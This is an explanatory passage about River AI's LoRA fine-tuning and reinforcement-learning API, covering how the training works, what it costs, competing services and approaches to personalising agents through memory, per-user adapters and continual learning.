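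American payroll records are less reassuring about young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used monthly data on millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They compared occupations that AI could affect strongly, such as software development and customer service, with less exposed ones, such as nursing assistance. After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, even when the researchers allowed for changes that hit a whole firm at once. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

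The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Where they mostly use it to support their own work, young people's employment did not fall in the same way. This pattern fits River's claim that how a system is used can determine whether it replaces people, but the study cannot prove that AI caused the fall. Another possible explanation is that technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found much the same pattern when they left those companies out, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule out other causes.

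Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory (2026) looked for a wider effect in *Labor market impacts of AI*, a study for Anthropic. They measured which occupations people were already using Claude for and compared these with US government survey data on employment. Unemployment had not risen noticeably among workers in the most affected occupations since late 2022. Among people aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting new jobs in those occupations had dropped by about 14%, a barely statistically significant result. Like the payroll study, this suggests that slower hiring of young people is the first sign of trouble, though Anthropic sells AI and has an interest in the findings.

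Anthropic's records also suggest that businesses use AI differently from individuals. The company's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 sorted a large sample of conversations by whether the user had handed over a task or worked through it with the model. Users handed over the task in about half the conversations in the consumer app, compared with 77% among businesses that had built Claude into their own software. Handing over a task doesn't necessarily eliminate a job, and software that calls a model automatically will naturally look more automated. Still, River's API serves the kind of customer that tends to delegate whole tasks, while the individuals the essay is meant to help more often work alongside the model.

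No study has yet tested how personal AI like River's affects people's incomes. Freelancers may be the closest comparison, because they choose their own tools and keep whatever they earn by using them. In *Is generative AI a job killer?*, Xiang Hui and Oren Reshef (2025) studied Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They found that freelancers in the most affected occupations, such as copy-editing, won about 2% fewer contracts and earned about 5% less than freelancers in other fields. Experienced freelancers with strong records did no better than the rest, and may have done worse. Freelancers could use the new tools, but so could their competitors and clients. The tools were also general models that had no special information about the person using them, so the study leaves open whether an agent trained on one person's experience would have protected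 that person's income.

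## The first product and how it trains a model

### The River API

The River API lets a developer retrain an open-weight model by writing a short Python program. The program runs on the developer's own computer and sends data and instructions over the internet to River, which does the work that needs specialised chips.

To use the product, a developer installs a client, a small piece of software that passes on the developer's instructions. Versions 0.1.0 and 0.1.1 of River's client appeared on PyPI, the public index of Python software, on 10 June 2026, the day Babuschkin announced the company (PyPI, 2026). Developers could therefore install the client at launch, but the upload date doesn't show when River began accepting customers. Such low version numbers conventionally mean that software is at an early stage and that its maker may still change how it works.

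River describes the service in *River AI*, its listing on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online shop for business software. The service offers open-weight models with 35 billion to 1 trillion parameters (weights). Customers can use a model as it is, fine-tune it on examples or train it by reinforcement learning. They can also save checkpoints and use them later to generate text or train further.

River AI's *river-client*, the page where developers download the client, uses Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-FP8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as its example. The model has 35 billion weights (35B), uses about 3 billion of them to process each token (A3B), and stores each weight as an 8-bit number (FP8), so it takes up about 35 gigabytes. Like many large open-weight models, it is a mixture of experts, in which a small switch picks a few of the model's many sub-networks for each token.

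The example program has four main instructions:

| Instruction | What River's machines do |
|---|---|
| `create_model` | Add a small set of trainable weights to an existing model, the base model |
| `forward_backward` | Run the developer's data through the model, measure the error, and calculate how a change in each trainable weight would affect it |
| `optim_step` | Change the trainable weights slightly to reduce the error |
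| `sample` | Generate text with the weights as they now stand |

A company might have a collection of customers' questions with good answers. At each point in an answer, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The usual measure of error, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If training raises that probability from 25% to 50%, the error falls from 1.39 to 0.69. The developer repeats the second and third instructions over the whole collection, usually in batches.

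River divides training into small steps instead of offering a single "train" button, so the developer chooses the data, the measure of error, the size of each change and when to stop. This suits an experienced machine-learning engineer, who can try unusual training methods without managing any chips. It is very different from a product that changes when its owner asks it to speak more casually.

### LoRA

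The trainable weights that River adds are a LoRA adapter. Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, in 2021. Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are large tables of numbers that the model multiplies with its internal representation of the text. Full fine-tuning can change every number in every matrix. LoRA leaves the original matrix W alone and trains a correction to it, which is the product of two much smaller matrices:

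W′ = W + BA

If a matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, the setting in River's example, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Together they contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as W. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix the same size as W, which the model can add to W.

The saving limits what the correction can do. When 4,096 numbers arrive at this matrix, A combines them into 16, and B uses those 16 to adjust the 4,096 numbers that leave it. The correction can therefore respond to only 16 features of the input at that point in the model, whereas full fine-tuning has no such limit. B normally starts as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did before.

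SiliconANGLE's *Personalized AI startup River AI raises $1.1B* (2026) describes LoRA as adding artificial neurons to a model and contrasts it with retraining from scratch. Full fine-tuning is the better comparison, since it also starts from a trained model and is what most companies would do without LoRA.

Full fine-tuning needs far more memory than training a LoRA adapter. Adam, a common training method, stores two running averages and the latest calculated change for each weight it trains. At four bytes each, these take 12 bytes per weight, or 420 gigabytes for a model with 35 billion weights. If the 0.8% figure held for the whole model, a LoRA adapter would need about 3 gigabytes. The actual share depends on the rank and the shapes of the matrices, and is higher when the matrices are small.

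### When LoRA is good enough

LoRA's limits matter to River because the listing offers customers only LoRA, not full fine-tuning. The most relevant tests come from Thinking Machines, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues there compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on several Llama and Qwen models, using ranks from 1 to 512.

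With small and medium-sized collections of examples, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning and about as fast. It fell behind when the adapter was too small for the amount it had to learn, and it performed less well when the researchers processed very large batches of examples at once. Some earlier work had added adapters only to the attention layers, which relate tokens to each other. This did worse than adding them to all the layers, even with the same number of trainable weights.

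In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Schulman and colleagues attribute this to how little information each attempt provides. A pass or fail is at most one bit, so 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems give at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for a model with 8 billion weights has around 3 million numbers to store them in. Example answers provide information with every token, so they can fill an adapter much sooner.

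Thinking Machines sells LoRA training, so it benefits from these findings, but they are broadly compatible with other researchers' results that are less favourable to LoRA. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Dan Biderman and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 7 billion weights on programming and mathematics, sometimes on billions of tokens of new text. LoRA at the usual ranks learned clearly less than full fine-tuning, but the model kept more of its other abilities.

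A River customer who wants a model to do a known task more reliably, or in a particular style, can therefore probably use LoRA without losing much. LoRA is riskier for teaching a model a large new subject. One person's emails and corrections are small by these standards, so adapter size is unlikely to be the main obstacle to personal AI.

### Training against a score

A company often has no collection of good answers but can recognise a good answer when it sees one. In that case it can use reinforcement learning instead.

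A tutorial by Thinking Machines shows this on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with 7,473 in its training set. The model writes out its reasoning and puts its final answer in a marked box, and a short program compares the number in the box with the correct one. The training goes as follows:

1. Send the latest weights to the machines that generate text.
2. Generate several attempts at each problem.
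3. Score each attempt and subtract the average score for that problem.
4. Use the results to change the weights, then start again.

Say the problem is the cost of seven pens at $3 each, and the model's four attempts give $21, $24, $10 and $28. The program scores them 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, so the correct attempt ends up with 0.75 and each of the others with −0.25. These numbers are called advantages. A simple formula for the change in the weights, known as a policy gradient, is:

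g = (1/G) × Σ A<sub>i</sub> ∇ log p(y<sub>i</sub>)

Here G is the number of attempts, A<sub>i</sub> is the advantage of attempt i, and p(y<sub>i</sub>) is the probability that the model writes it. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction to move the weights to make the attempt more likely. The formula adds up these directions, counting the good attempt positively and the bad ones negatively, and training moves the weights a small step in the resulting direction. The probability of a whole attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* explains. The change therefore affects every token in the attempt, including those that had no bearing on whether the answer was right.

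There are many variants. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes one that compares each attempt's score with the average of the others. In the pens example, this gives 1 and −⅓ instead of 0.75 and −0.25. The ratio between the good and bad attempts is the same, so with a fixed group size the change amounts to a larger step.

If every attempt at a problem gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from it. This happens when a problem is too easy or too hard. A model that solves a certain kind of problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of failing all eight attempts. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on tasks the model can already do occasionally. Developers often fine-tune the model on examples first to get it to that point, as the AlphaStar team did when it started from a program that imitated human players.

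Only the customer knows what a good result is, so the customer, not River, has to write the program that scores results. That program has to give the right score almost every time. In the pens example, bad reasoning that happens to end at $21 gets full marks, and training will encourage it.

### The cost of a run

In River's example, a reinforcement-learning run that generates 500 million tokens costs less than $1,000, or less than $2 per million. If that total also covers training on those tokens, generating them costs even less.

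For comparison, gentic.news' *Kimi K2.6* lists a standard price of $3.50 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. But Kimi is much larger than the Qwen model in River's example program, and smaller models are cheaper to run, so the two prices alone don't show that River is cheap.

The number of attempts a customer gets for $1,000 depends mostly on how long each one is. At 1,000 tokens each, 500 million tokens would be enough for half a million attempts, or 67 at every training problem in GSM8K. An agent that reads files, runs programs and corrects its mistakes may generate 50,000 tokens in one attempt. The same money would then pay for only 10,000 attempts, at up to 10 cents each. Agents also read far more than they write, because the model has to process the earlier steps each time it continues.

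Buyers on AWS pay in credits worth one cent each. River's listing doesn't include a rate per token, so a buyer can't work out the cost of a run from it. According to an AI-generated summary in the listing, River charges less for parts of a prompt it has recently processed, charges monthly for storing checkpoints, and quotes prices for longer texts on request. The credits are non-refundable. A developer would be wise to start with a small run and use it to estimate the cost of a larger one.

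### Moving the weights

River AI said in its August 2026 press release that it handles three engineering problems for customers: "fast weight transfers, sampling-training consistency, and elastic compute".

One group of machines generates attempts and another trains on them, so the first group needs the new weights after every training step. vLLM (2026), a widely used open-source program for running models, sets up a connection once, before training starts. Then, for each update, it prepares the receiving machines, sends the weights in one or more pieces, and does any final processing, such as rounding the weights to a more compact format.

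A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Copying it over a single connection of 100 gigabits per second would take 160 seconds, and a run may have hundreds of training steps. A LoRA adapter with 0.8% as many numbers takes up 16 gigabytes and would arrive in just over a second. Real systems use many connections at once, but the ratio is the same. The advantage disappears if the training software adds the adapter to the base weights first and sends the whole result.

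Some attempts are still unfinished when new weights arrive. The system can wait for them, which leaves expensive chips idle until the slowest attempt ends. It can discard them, which wastes the work. Or it can continue them with the new weights, so that two slightly different models write parts of the same attempt. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops open-source AI software, built a training system called Miles that generates attempts and trains the model at the same time, and updates the weights with as little interruption as possible. This keeps the chips busy, but some attempts come from older weights.

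### Keeping generation and training consistent

The policy gradient formula assumes that the model being trained is the model that generated the attempts. As in AlphaStar, delay can make this untrue. With language models, it can also be untrue because the two groups of machines can calculate different probabilities from the same weights.

One reason is rounding. The software that generates text works one token at a time and often uses 8-bit numbers for speed, while the training software processes a whole attempt at once and usually uses more precision. In a mixture of experts, a tiny rounding difference can also send a token to a different sub-network, which widens the gap.

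Suppose the generating machines give a token a probability of 50% and the training machines calculate 50.5%, which is 1% higher. These mismatches compound, because the probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the training machines' figure is 1% too high for every token, their probability for the whole attempt is too high by a factor of 1.01<sup>100</sup>, or about 2.7, after 100 tokens, and by a factor of about 21,000 after 1,000 tokens.

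This case is pessimistic, because real errors go in both directions and partly cancel. If they were random and independent, the typical factor would be about 1.1 after 100 tokens and would take around 10,000 tokens to reach 2.7. Short answers to mathematics problems would then be fairly safe, but an agent can easily write 10,000 tokens in one task. The errors also may not be random, because old weights can shift the probabilities of many tokens in the same direction.

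The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies the effect of each token by the ratio of its probability under the current weights to its probability when the model wrote it. If a token had a probability of 50% when the model wrote it and has 60% now, the ratio is 1.2 and the token counts for 20% more. In principle this makes old attempts as useful as new ones, but a few tokens or attempts with very high ratios can dominate the update and send the weights in a bad direction.

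Many systems therefore limit the ratio. *RL Training*, Together AI's manual for its training software, offers a choice of methods. One applies the ratio with no limit, which the manual describes as simpler but less stable. Another limits the ratio's influence once it moves more than 0.2 away from 1, and a further setting corrects for old attempts. These limits prevent large mistakes but make the calculated direction slightly wrong on average, so it is better to avoid the mismatch.

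Customers of some services can check this themselves. The Thinking Machines documentation shows how to retrieve the probabilities that the training machines calculated for each token. A developer can compare these with the probabilities from the machines that generated the text, and stop the run if the two diverge. River's claim to handle consistency would be much easier to judge if the company published such a comparison for each of its models.

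### Sharing the machines

River's third problem, "elastic compute", is supplying chips when a customer needs them and using them for something else when the customer doesn't. River says a complex reinforcement-learning run takes 15 to 20 minutes. Generating 500 million tokens in 20 minutes would mean producing about 417,000 a second, which takes many chips. A company that trains a model once a week would not want to own that many chips, and it would be hard to rent them for 20 minutes.

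A training run also has gaps, because the chips do no work for a customer while that customer's program scores a set of attempts. Someone who rents the chips by the hour pays for this time, but a River customer pays only for tokens, so River bears the cost of idle chips. Charging by the token is profitable only if River can fill one customer's gaps with another customer's work.

LoRA leaves the base model unchanged, so many customers can share one copy. If 100 customers each had their own version of a model with 35 billion one-byte weights, they would need 3.5 terabytes of storage. One shared copy takes 35 gigabytes, and 100 adapters, each with 0.8% as many weights stored at two bytes apiece, add another 56 gigabytes. The machines can then process requests from several customers together, applying the right adapter to each.

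Customers who share the service may have to wait for each other at busy times, and the service must never mix up their data or adapters. River describes its training sessions as isolated, and AWS Marketplace shows a SOC 2 Type 2 report for the company, meaning an outside auditor has examined how its security controls worked over a period. That is reasonable assurance for a business. But customers still have to send their data to River, which runs the service on Amazon's cloud, so the first product does not give them the privacy of a model running on their own device.

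### Tinker and other similar services

Thinking Machines released a very similar product, Tinker, in October 2025, eight months before River's announcement. It too lets developers fine-tune open-weight models with LoRA by sending instructions from a Python program. *TrainingClient*, a Thinking Machines reference page for developers, lists `forward_backward` and `optim_step` among the main instructions, and River uses the same names.

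In the Tinker tutorial, the developer saves the weights and sets up a new connection for generating text at every training step, whereas in River's example the developer simply asks the model for text and gets it from the current weights. Tinker also covers a wider range of model sizes. *Tinker becomes metered model infrastructure*, by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, describes customers starting with cheap models of 1 to 8 billion weights and moving up to very large ones such as Kimi K2 without changing tools. River's models start at 35 billion weights, which is a slightly odd choice for a company that aims to build personal AI, because small models are the easiest to run at home.

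Other companies have adopted the same design. Baseten, which runs AI models for businesses, says its training service has the same structure as Tinker and uses the same names. It guarantees that customers generate text from the exact checkpoint they have just trained, which removes one source of inconsistency. One of its guides trains the same Qwen model that River uses as its example. Baseten charges by the token for training but by chip time for running the finished model, while River charges by the token for both. River's method is better for a customer who uses a model occasionally, but chip time can be cheaper for one who runs it all day.

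Fireworks AI has an experimental system that starts new attempts as soon as there is room, even while training is under way, and it can run on machines shared between customers. The company advertises its services in *Own your intelligence*, whose title closely resembles Babuschkin's statement that River exists to let people and companies "own their intelligence". Fireworks says that Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, used reinforcement learning to improve the open-weight model Kimi K3, and that the share of legal tasks on which the model met every requirement rose from 10.8% to 19.7%. This is a seller's account of a customer's success, but it concerns the kind of long, specialised work that River hopes to attract.

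The hedge fund Bridgewater has the best-described project of any Tinker customer. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* reports that the fund wanted a model to make small judgments that its investors find easy to make but hard to explain, such as whether a news article matters to an executive. Bridgewater first paid outside contractors to label documents, but many of the labels were wrong. It then trained a model on those labels, had the model relabel the same documents, and asked its investors to settle only the cases where the model and the contractors disagreed. After fine-tuning on the corrected labels, a Qwen model was right 84.7% of the time, against 78.2% for the best closed model tested, and it cost nearly 14 times less to run.

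Bridgewater and Thinking Machines did the evaluation themselves, and both had a reason to want a good result. Closed models have also improved since then. Even so, the project shows the difficulty of collecting the investors' judgment, which the closed models lacked. Doing this efficiently took more ingenuity than the training did. River can make training quick and cheap, but its customers will still have to collect their own experts' judgment.

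River's first product therefore entered an existing market with a design that developers already knew. That makes switching easy, both for Tinker users who want to try River and for River customers who want to leave. River could still do well if its service is faster, cheaper or more reliable than its competitors', but the design gives it no obvious advantage.

### What the customer owns

At the end of a run, the customer has a checkpoint of the adapter, which contains the matrices A and B for each part of the model that LoRA changed. The adapter is useless without its base model because it was trained to correct that model's particular W. Anyone who has both can merge them once into a complete model that runs wherever the base model does.

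The customer doesn't own the base model, and the model's licence continues to apply. For example, gentic.news lists Kimi K2.6 under a modified MIT licence. The standard MIT licence lets people do almost anything with the material. For the original Kimi K2, Moonshot's modification requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Few of River's customers will ever be that large, but other licences have different conditions, and a company should read them before building a product on a model. Permissive licences generally let people keep using the copies they already have, which gives some protection if Chinese laboratories stop releasing new models, as Babuschkin fears they might.

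A customer's control over the adapter depends largely on whether they can download it. Tinker customers can, and Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* allow them to use downloaded fine-tuned models in their own environment for lawful purposes. River says its customers own their models and can save checkpoints for later use or further training. But its AWS listing and its client's download page don't mention downloading models, and both describe models that River hosts. Anyone choosing River because they want to own their model should get written confirmation that they can download it before training anything important.

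If River does not allow downloads, its customers own their adapters in a much weaker sense. They could use them only through River's service, at River's prices, and would lose them if the company closed. They would depend on River much as users of a closed model depend on its provider, and River was founded to end that kind of dependence.

Leaving River would still be easier than leaving the maker of a closed model. The customer has the training data and the scoring program, and can download the same base model or find it at another company, as Baseten's guide shows for Qwen. They could repeat the training there and get a similar but not identical adapter. If River's own example is typical, this would cost about $1,000 and take some engineering time. A customer of a closed model can't do this, since nobody else can legally offer the same base model.

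Using a downloaded adapter requires a machine that can run the model. At one byte per weight, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fits on a well-equipped desktop computer with 64 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights needs more than a terabyte, and so a server with many specialised chips. Most people with an adapter for a model that size would have to pay someone else to run it.

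## The promised next step: agents that keep learning from one person

Using the River API requires programming skills. River's larger promise is an agent that learns one person's style, preferences and goals through ordinary use. In a July 2026 post quoted by SiliconANGLE, Babuschkin wrote, "It is yours, not rented, and you have real control over it." The company said it would next add "personalization and continual learning for agents". Continual learning means learning from new experience without losing earlier abilities. Babuschkin told General Catalyst that a model might eventually improve automatically from its interactions with its user.

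River also plans a device to run the agent. Its job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Hardware, RTL Design Engineer* mentions "personal hardware for local inference". Local inference means running a trained model on a machine the user owns. The engineer would design a custom chip for AI calculations. The company also plans a compiler, software that converts existing models into a form that runs efficiently on that chip.

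By early December 2026, River had not released or publicly demonstrated the agent or the device. In November, Newcomer's *13 Videos from CVAI*, a summary of talks at an industry summit, still described River as building for businesses and "eventually individuals", and reported that its first product lets companies train and run models on their own hardware. River's AWS listing describes a service that runs on River's machines, so either River had added the option of using customers' hardware by November or the summary is imprecise.

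The chip was still at the design stage. Fast AI Jobs' *Applied Researcher* (2026) lists 23 vacancies in late November at River, which has 11 to 50 employees. Several are for engineers who check a chip's design before a factory makes it. A new processor commonly takes two years or more from first design to sale, so River is unlikely to sell one before 2028. It could sell a device sooner by using another company's chip.

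The agent could learn from its owner in three main ways. It could keep written notes, train a separate adapter for each person, or keep updating its weights as feedback arrives. Large companies already offer note-keeping to hundreds of millions of people.

### Notes that the model rereads

ChatGPT and Claude both have memory features that don't change the model's weights. The software saves pieces of text about the user and adds the relevant ones to the model's input in later conversations. A saved note such as "prefers short answers" then works much as if the user had just typed it.

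According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves its memory during a conversation as separate topics, such as the user's job, projects, colleagues and preferred way of working. It leaves out sensitive subjects such as health and religion unless the user opts in, and never saves some information, such as government ID numbers. ChatGPT can draw on more sources. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, the user's own instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail.

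The notes are text, normally stored on the provider's servers, though a person could keep the same notes in a file at home. They cost very little to make. The main expense is having the model reread them with each request. If the software adds 2,000 tokens of notes to each of 50 requests a day, the model reads an extra 100,000 tokens a day, which would cost 10 cents at $1 per million tokens.

Memories are easy to correct because the user can read them. A Claude user can open a topic and edit or delete it, and the change applies to every later conversation. Deleting information completely takes more care, because in both Claude and ChatGPT, deleting a chat can leave behind a memory drawn from it. OpenAI tells users to delete the saved memory, the original chat, and any file or connected app containing the same information. It may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. A button marked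 "Don't mention this again" reduces references to a memory but doesn't delete it. ChatGPT's memory summary can also omit details that the system still uses.

OpenAI may also use chats and remembered information from personal ChatGPT accounts to improve its models if the user has left on the setting that allows this. Deleting a note afterwards would not undo any training that had already used it.

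Memory features are improving. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT's recall of facts rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and the rate at which it followed a user's preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. These figures come from OpenAI's tests of its own product, but they suggest that written notes still fail fairly often and that River is competing with memory features that get better every year.

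Notes work best for things people can put into words. A lawyer can write "use British spelling" but may find it much harder to explain why one draft sounds like her and another doesn't. Bridgewater had this problem with its investors' judgments. Training on examples might capture what the notes leave out, which is the main reason to change the model's weights.

### A separate adapter for each person

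The simplest way to make an agent learn from one person is to give each user a LoRA adapter like those River's API already trains. The training data might be a person's emails, documents or code, along with the requests that led to them. The adapter makes the model more likely to write like that person, without adding anything to the prompt.

An adapter with 0.8% as many weights as a 35-billion-parameter model takes up about 560 megabytes, so it fits easily on a phone, though the base model may not. Two thousand emails of 200 tokens each come to 400,000 tokens, and training the adapter on them three times would cost $2.40 at $2 per million tokens, which is roughly the ceiling implied by River's example. Judging the result is harder, because nobody has a test for how well a model imitates one particular lawyer.

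The owner can remove everything the adapter has learned by deleting it. Removing one item, such as a former client's name, is harder because it isn't stored in any single number in the file. The reliable method is to take the item out of the training data and train a new adapter, which costs only $2.40 if the owner has kept the data.

Alireza Salemi and Hamed Zamani (2025) compared this approach with stored text in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Privacy-Preserving Personalization of Large Language Models*. They used seven sets of personal tasks, such as writing a headline in a particular journalist's style or predicting how a particular shopper would rate a product. One version searched the user's past writing for relevant examples and put them in the prompt. Another trained a LoRA adapter for each user on the same history. Compared with a model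 that had no personal information, stored text improved results by an average of 14.92%, adapters by 1.07%, and the two together by 15.98%.

This result counts against per-user training but doesn't settle the question, because the base model was an older kind and the tasks were short. Salemi and Zamani also found that adapters worked better for users with more data. In an earlier paper, *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024), Zhaoxuan Tan and colleagues reported that personal adapters beat prompt-based methods on the same collection of tasks. But they tested the users with the longest histories, and first trained the shared model on the same tasks using other people's data. Both papers can be right if an adapter needs a long history and a well-prepared base model before it adds much to a good search of the user's files.

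Adapters also have to be retrained each time the owner switches models, and better open-weight models appear every few months. Notes can move to a new model unchanged, and Anthropic has an experimental feature for importing them from a competitor's assistant. A company that promises lasting ownership therefore has a good reason to preserve the person's data and treat the adapter as replaceable.

### Repeated updates from feedback

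Training an adapter on a fixed collection of emails happens once, but Babuschkin wants a user's remarks to keep changing the weights. He told General Catalyst about two research directions, online reinforcement learning and on-policy self-distillation, and said River was still exploring where each fits best.

Online reinforcement learning treats users' reactions as scores. Cursor, which makes a code editor, described a working version in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025). Its model suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts or ignores. Cursor trained the model to make suggestions that people would accept and to stay silent when they probably wouldn't. It released new versions several times a day so that the training data came from a nearly current model. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them 28% more often.

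This shows that a company can run such a loop in a real product. But Cursor handled over 400 million requests a day and trained one model for everybody, whereas River would have to get useful updates from one person.

Self-distillation needs less data. Suppose the user says "be more casual". The training software runs the same model in two ways, once with that instruction in the prompt (the teacher) and once without it (the student). The student writes a reply. At each token, the software compares the two sets of probabilities and changes the student's weights to bring them closer. A common measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

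D = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

Here v runs over the possible next tokens, p(v) is the student's probability for each, and q(v) is the teacher's. Suppose a reply can open only with "Dear" or "Hey". The student gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the teacher, which is given the instruction, gives them 10% and 90%. The divergence is 1.36. If training moves the student to 50% each, it falls to 0.51, and it reaches zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. After training on enough replies, the model writes casually without being given the instruction.

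One short remark can thus produce a training signal on thousands of tokens, because the model supplies the details itself. But the teacher is only the same model with a note in its prompt, so if it misunderstands "casual", training will make the misunderstanding permanent. For a single instruction, self-distillation therefore gives the user mostly what a note would, but takes more computation. It becomes more attractive when a person has given hundreds of instructions, which would crowd the prompt and divide the model's attention.

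What the system has learned is then spread over the weights, usually those of an adapter, and the order of the updates matters. The owner can undo a bad update by going back to the checkpoint before it. Keeping a 560-megabyte adapter for every day of the year takes about 204 gigabytes, which is manageable. But to remove something the model learned in March, the owner has to return to the last checkpoint before it and repeat all the later updates. The owner also can't read the weights to see what changed, and has to test the model's behaviour instead.

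Noeri, a company founded by two Stanford professors that announced $110 million in funding in November 2026, has a more cautious plan for businesses. Its system improves the instructions, tools and choice of model for a task, and changes the model's weights only where that is worthwhile. It explains each change and sends it to a person for approval. A similar approach would suit personal AI, though few people would want to approve changes every evening.

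### Catastrophic forgetting

Repeated training can also damage what the model already knows. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989, in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*. They taught a small neural network to add one to other digits, then taught it to add two. It quickly lost the ability to add one. Researchers now call this catastrophic forgetting.

It happens because the same weights serve many purposes, and training on new data measures only the error on that data. For example, a tiny model might multiply two inputs by two weights and add the results. If both weights are 1, the inputs (1, 1) correctly give 2. Training the model to answer 3 for the inputs (1, 0) raises the first weight to 3, because only that weight affects the answer. The inputs (1, 1) now give 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would have given both correct answers, but training left the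 second weight at 1 because the old example wasn't in the data.

The most direct remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. Other methods penalise large changes or restrict training to a few weights. The AlphaStar team used versions of the first two by keeping past opponents in the league and holding the program close to human play. This is harder for a personal agent, because its base model was trained on trillions of tokens that the agent's owner doesn't have.

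LoRA reduces forgetting but doesn't prevent it. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model a stream of new facts and then retested it on general-knowledge questions it could answer before. Its score on the old questions fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and by 71% after LoRA training. The researchers' own method stores knowledge in a very large table of small entries and updates only the entries that are unusually active on the new facts. With that method the score fell by 11%, and the model learned just as many new facts. The model was small, with about 1.3 billion weights, and it needed the table built in, so an owner couldn't apply the method to just any model they downloaded.

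In *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), Kevin Lu and colleagues at Thinking Machines reported an experiment closer to River's aims. They wanted a model that knew their company's internal documents and still behaved like a good assistant, so they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the documents and ran two tests.

| Training | Questions about company documents | Following instructions |
|---|---:|---:|
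| None | 18% | 85% |
| Company documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% ordinary chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then distillation from the original model | 41% | 83% |

Training on the documents alone more than doubled the first score and nearly halved the second. Mixing in ordinary chat prevented most of the damage, but the model learned less. In the last step, the retrained model learned from the original model as its teacher, which restored most of the lost behaviour without erasing the new knowledge. An agent could alternate indefinitely between learning from its owner and recovering its general skills. But the experiment covers only one cycle, and a personal agent might go through hundreds.

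Some evidence supports the self-distillation method that Babuschkin mentioned. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues gave the teacher a worked example and trained the student to match the teacher. On science questions, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 70.2%, against 66.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, and lost much less of its ability on unrelated tests. They also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its original training, and it answered 89% of questions about them correctly, against 80% with ordinary fine-tuning.

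A model that had the right article in its prompt did about as well with no training. Self-distillation also took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. It worked poorly on a 3-billion-parameter model, which was not good enough at learning from examples in its prompt to be a useful teacher. This would matter if River wanted to use the method on very small devices.

Some researchers are more optimistic. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who now has a company working on continual learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He bases this on the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few little-used parts of a network. The best published evidence for that algorithm concerns a related problem, in which networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. He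 may be right about forgetting too, but nobody has yet shown a large language model learning from one person for years without damage.

### Why one person is hard to learn from

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone would give even a perfect training method little to work with. Someone who rates an agent five times a day provides at most 1,825 bits of information in a year. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that ordinary English contains roughly one bit per letter, so a year of ratings contains about as much information as a page of writing. The user could have written that page in an afternoon and given it to the agent as a note. Written corrections and the person's existing files contain much more information, so a good system would rely on those and use ratings sparingly.

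Feedback is also ambiguous. A person who rejects a draft email may dislike its tone, its length or its main point, or may have decided not to send an email at all. Someone who says "be more casual" while writing to a friend probably doesn't want casual letters to the tax office. The system has to guess how far each correction extends, and a wrong guess that goes into the weights will affect everything the agent does.

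Yuhan Liu, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi (2025) tested this kind of signal in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They searched large collections of real conversations for user messages that showed whether the previous answer had been satisfactory, and trained models on what they found. Using the content of the feedback improved answers to short, carefully written questions, but not to longer and more complex ones. The value of the feedback also depended heavily on how well the user had written the original request. River wants to learn from this sort of casual remark, and will find it mostly in long and messy tasks.

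Pooling data from many users would make each person's feedback easier to interpret. Tan and colleagues did something similar to get their best results, training the shared model on other users' data first. But those users have to give up some of their data, which fits awkwardly with a promise that each person keeps their own. River could pay volunteers for data or use public conversations, then do the personal part of the training privately.

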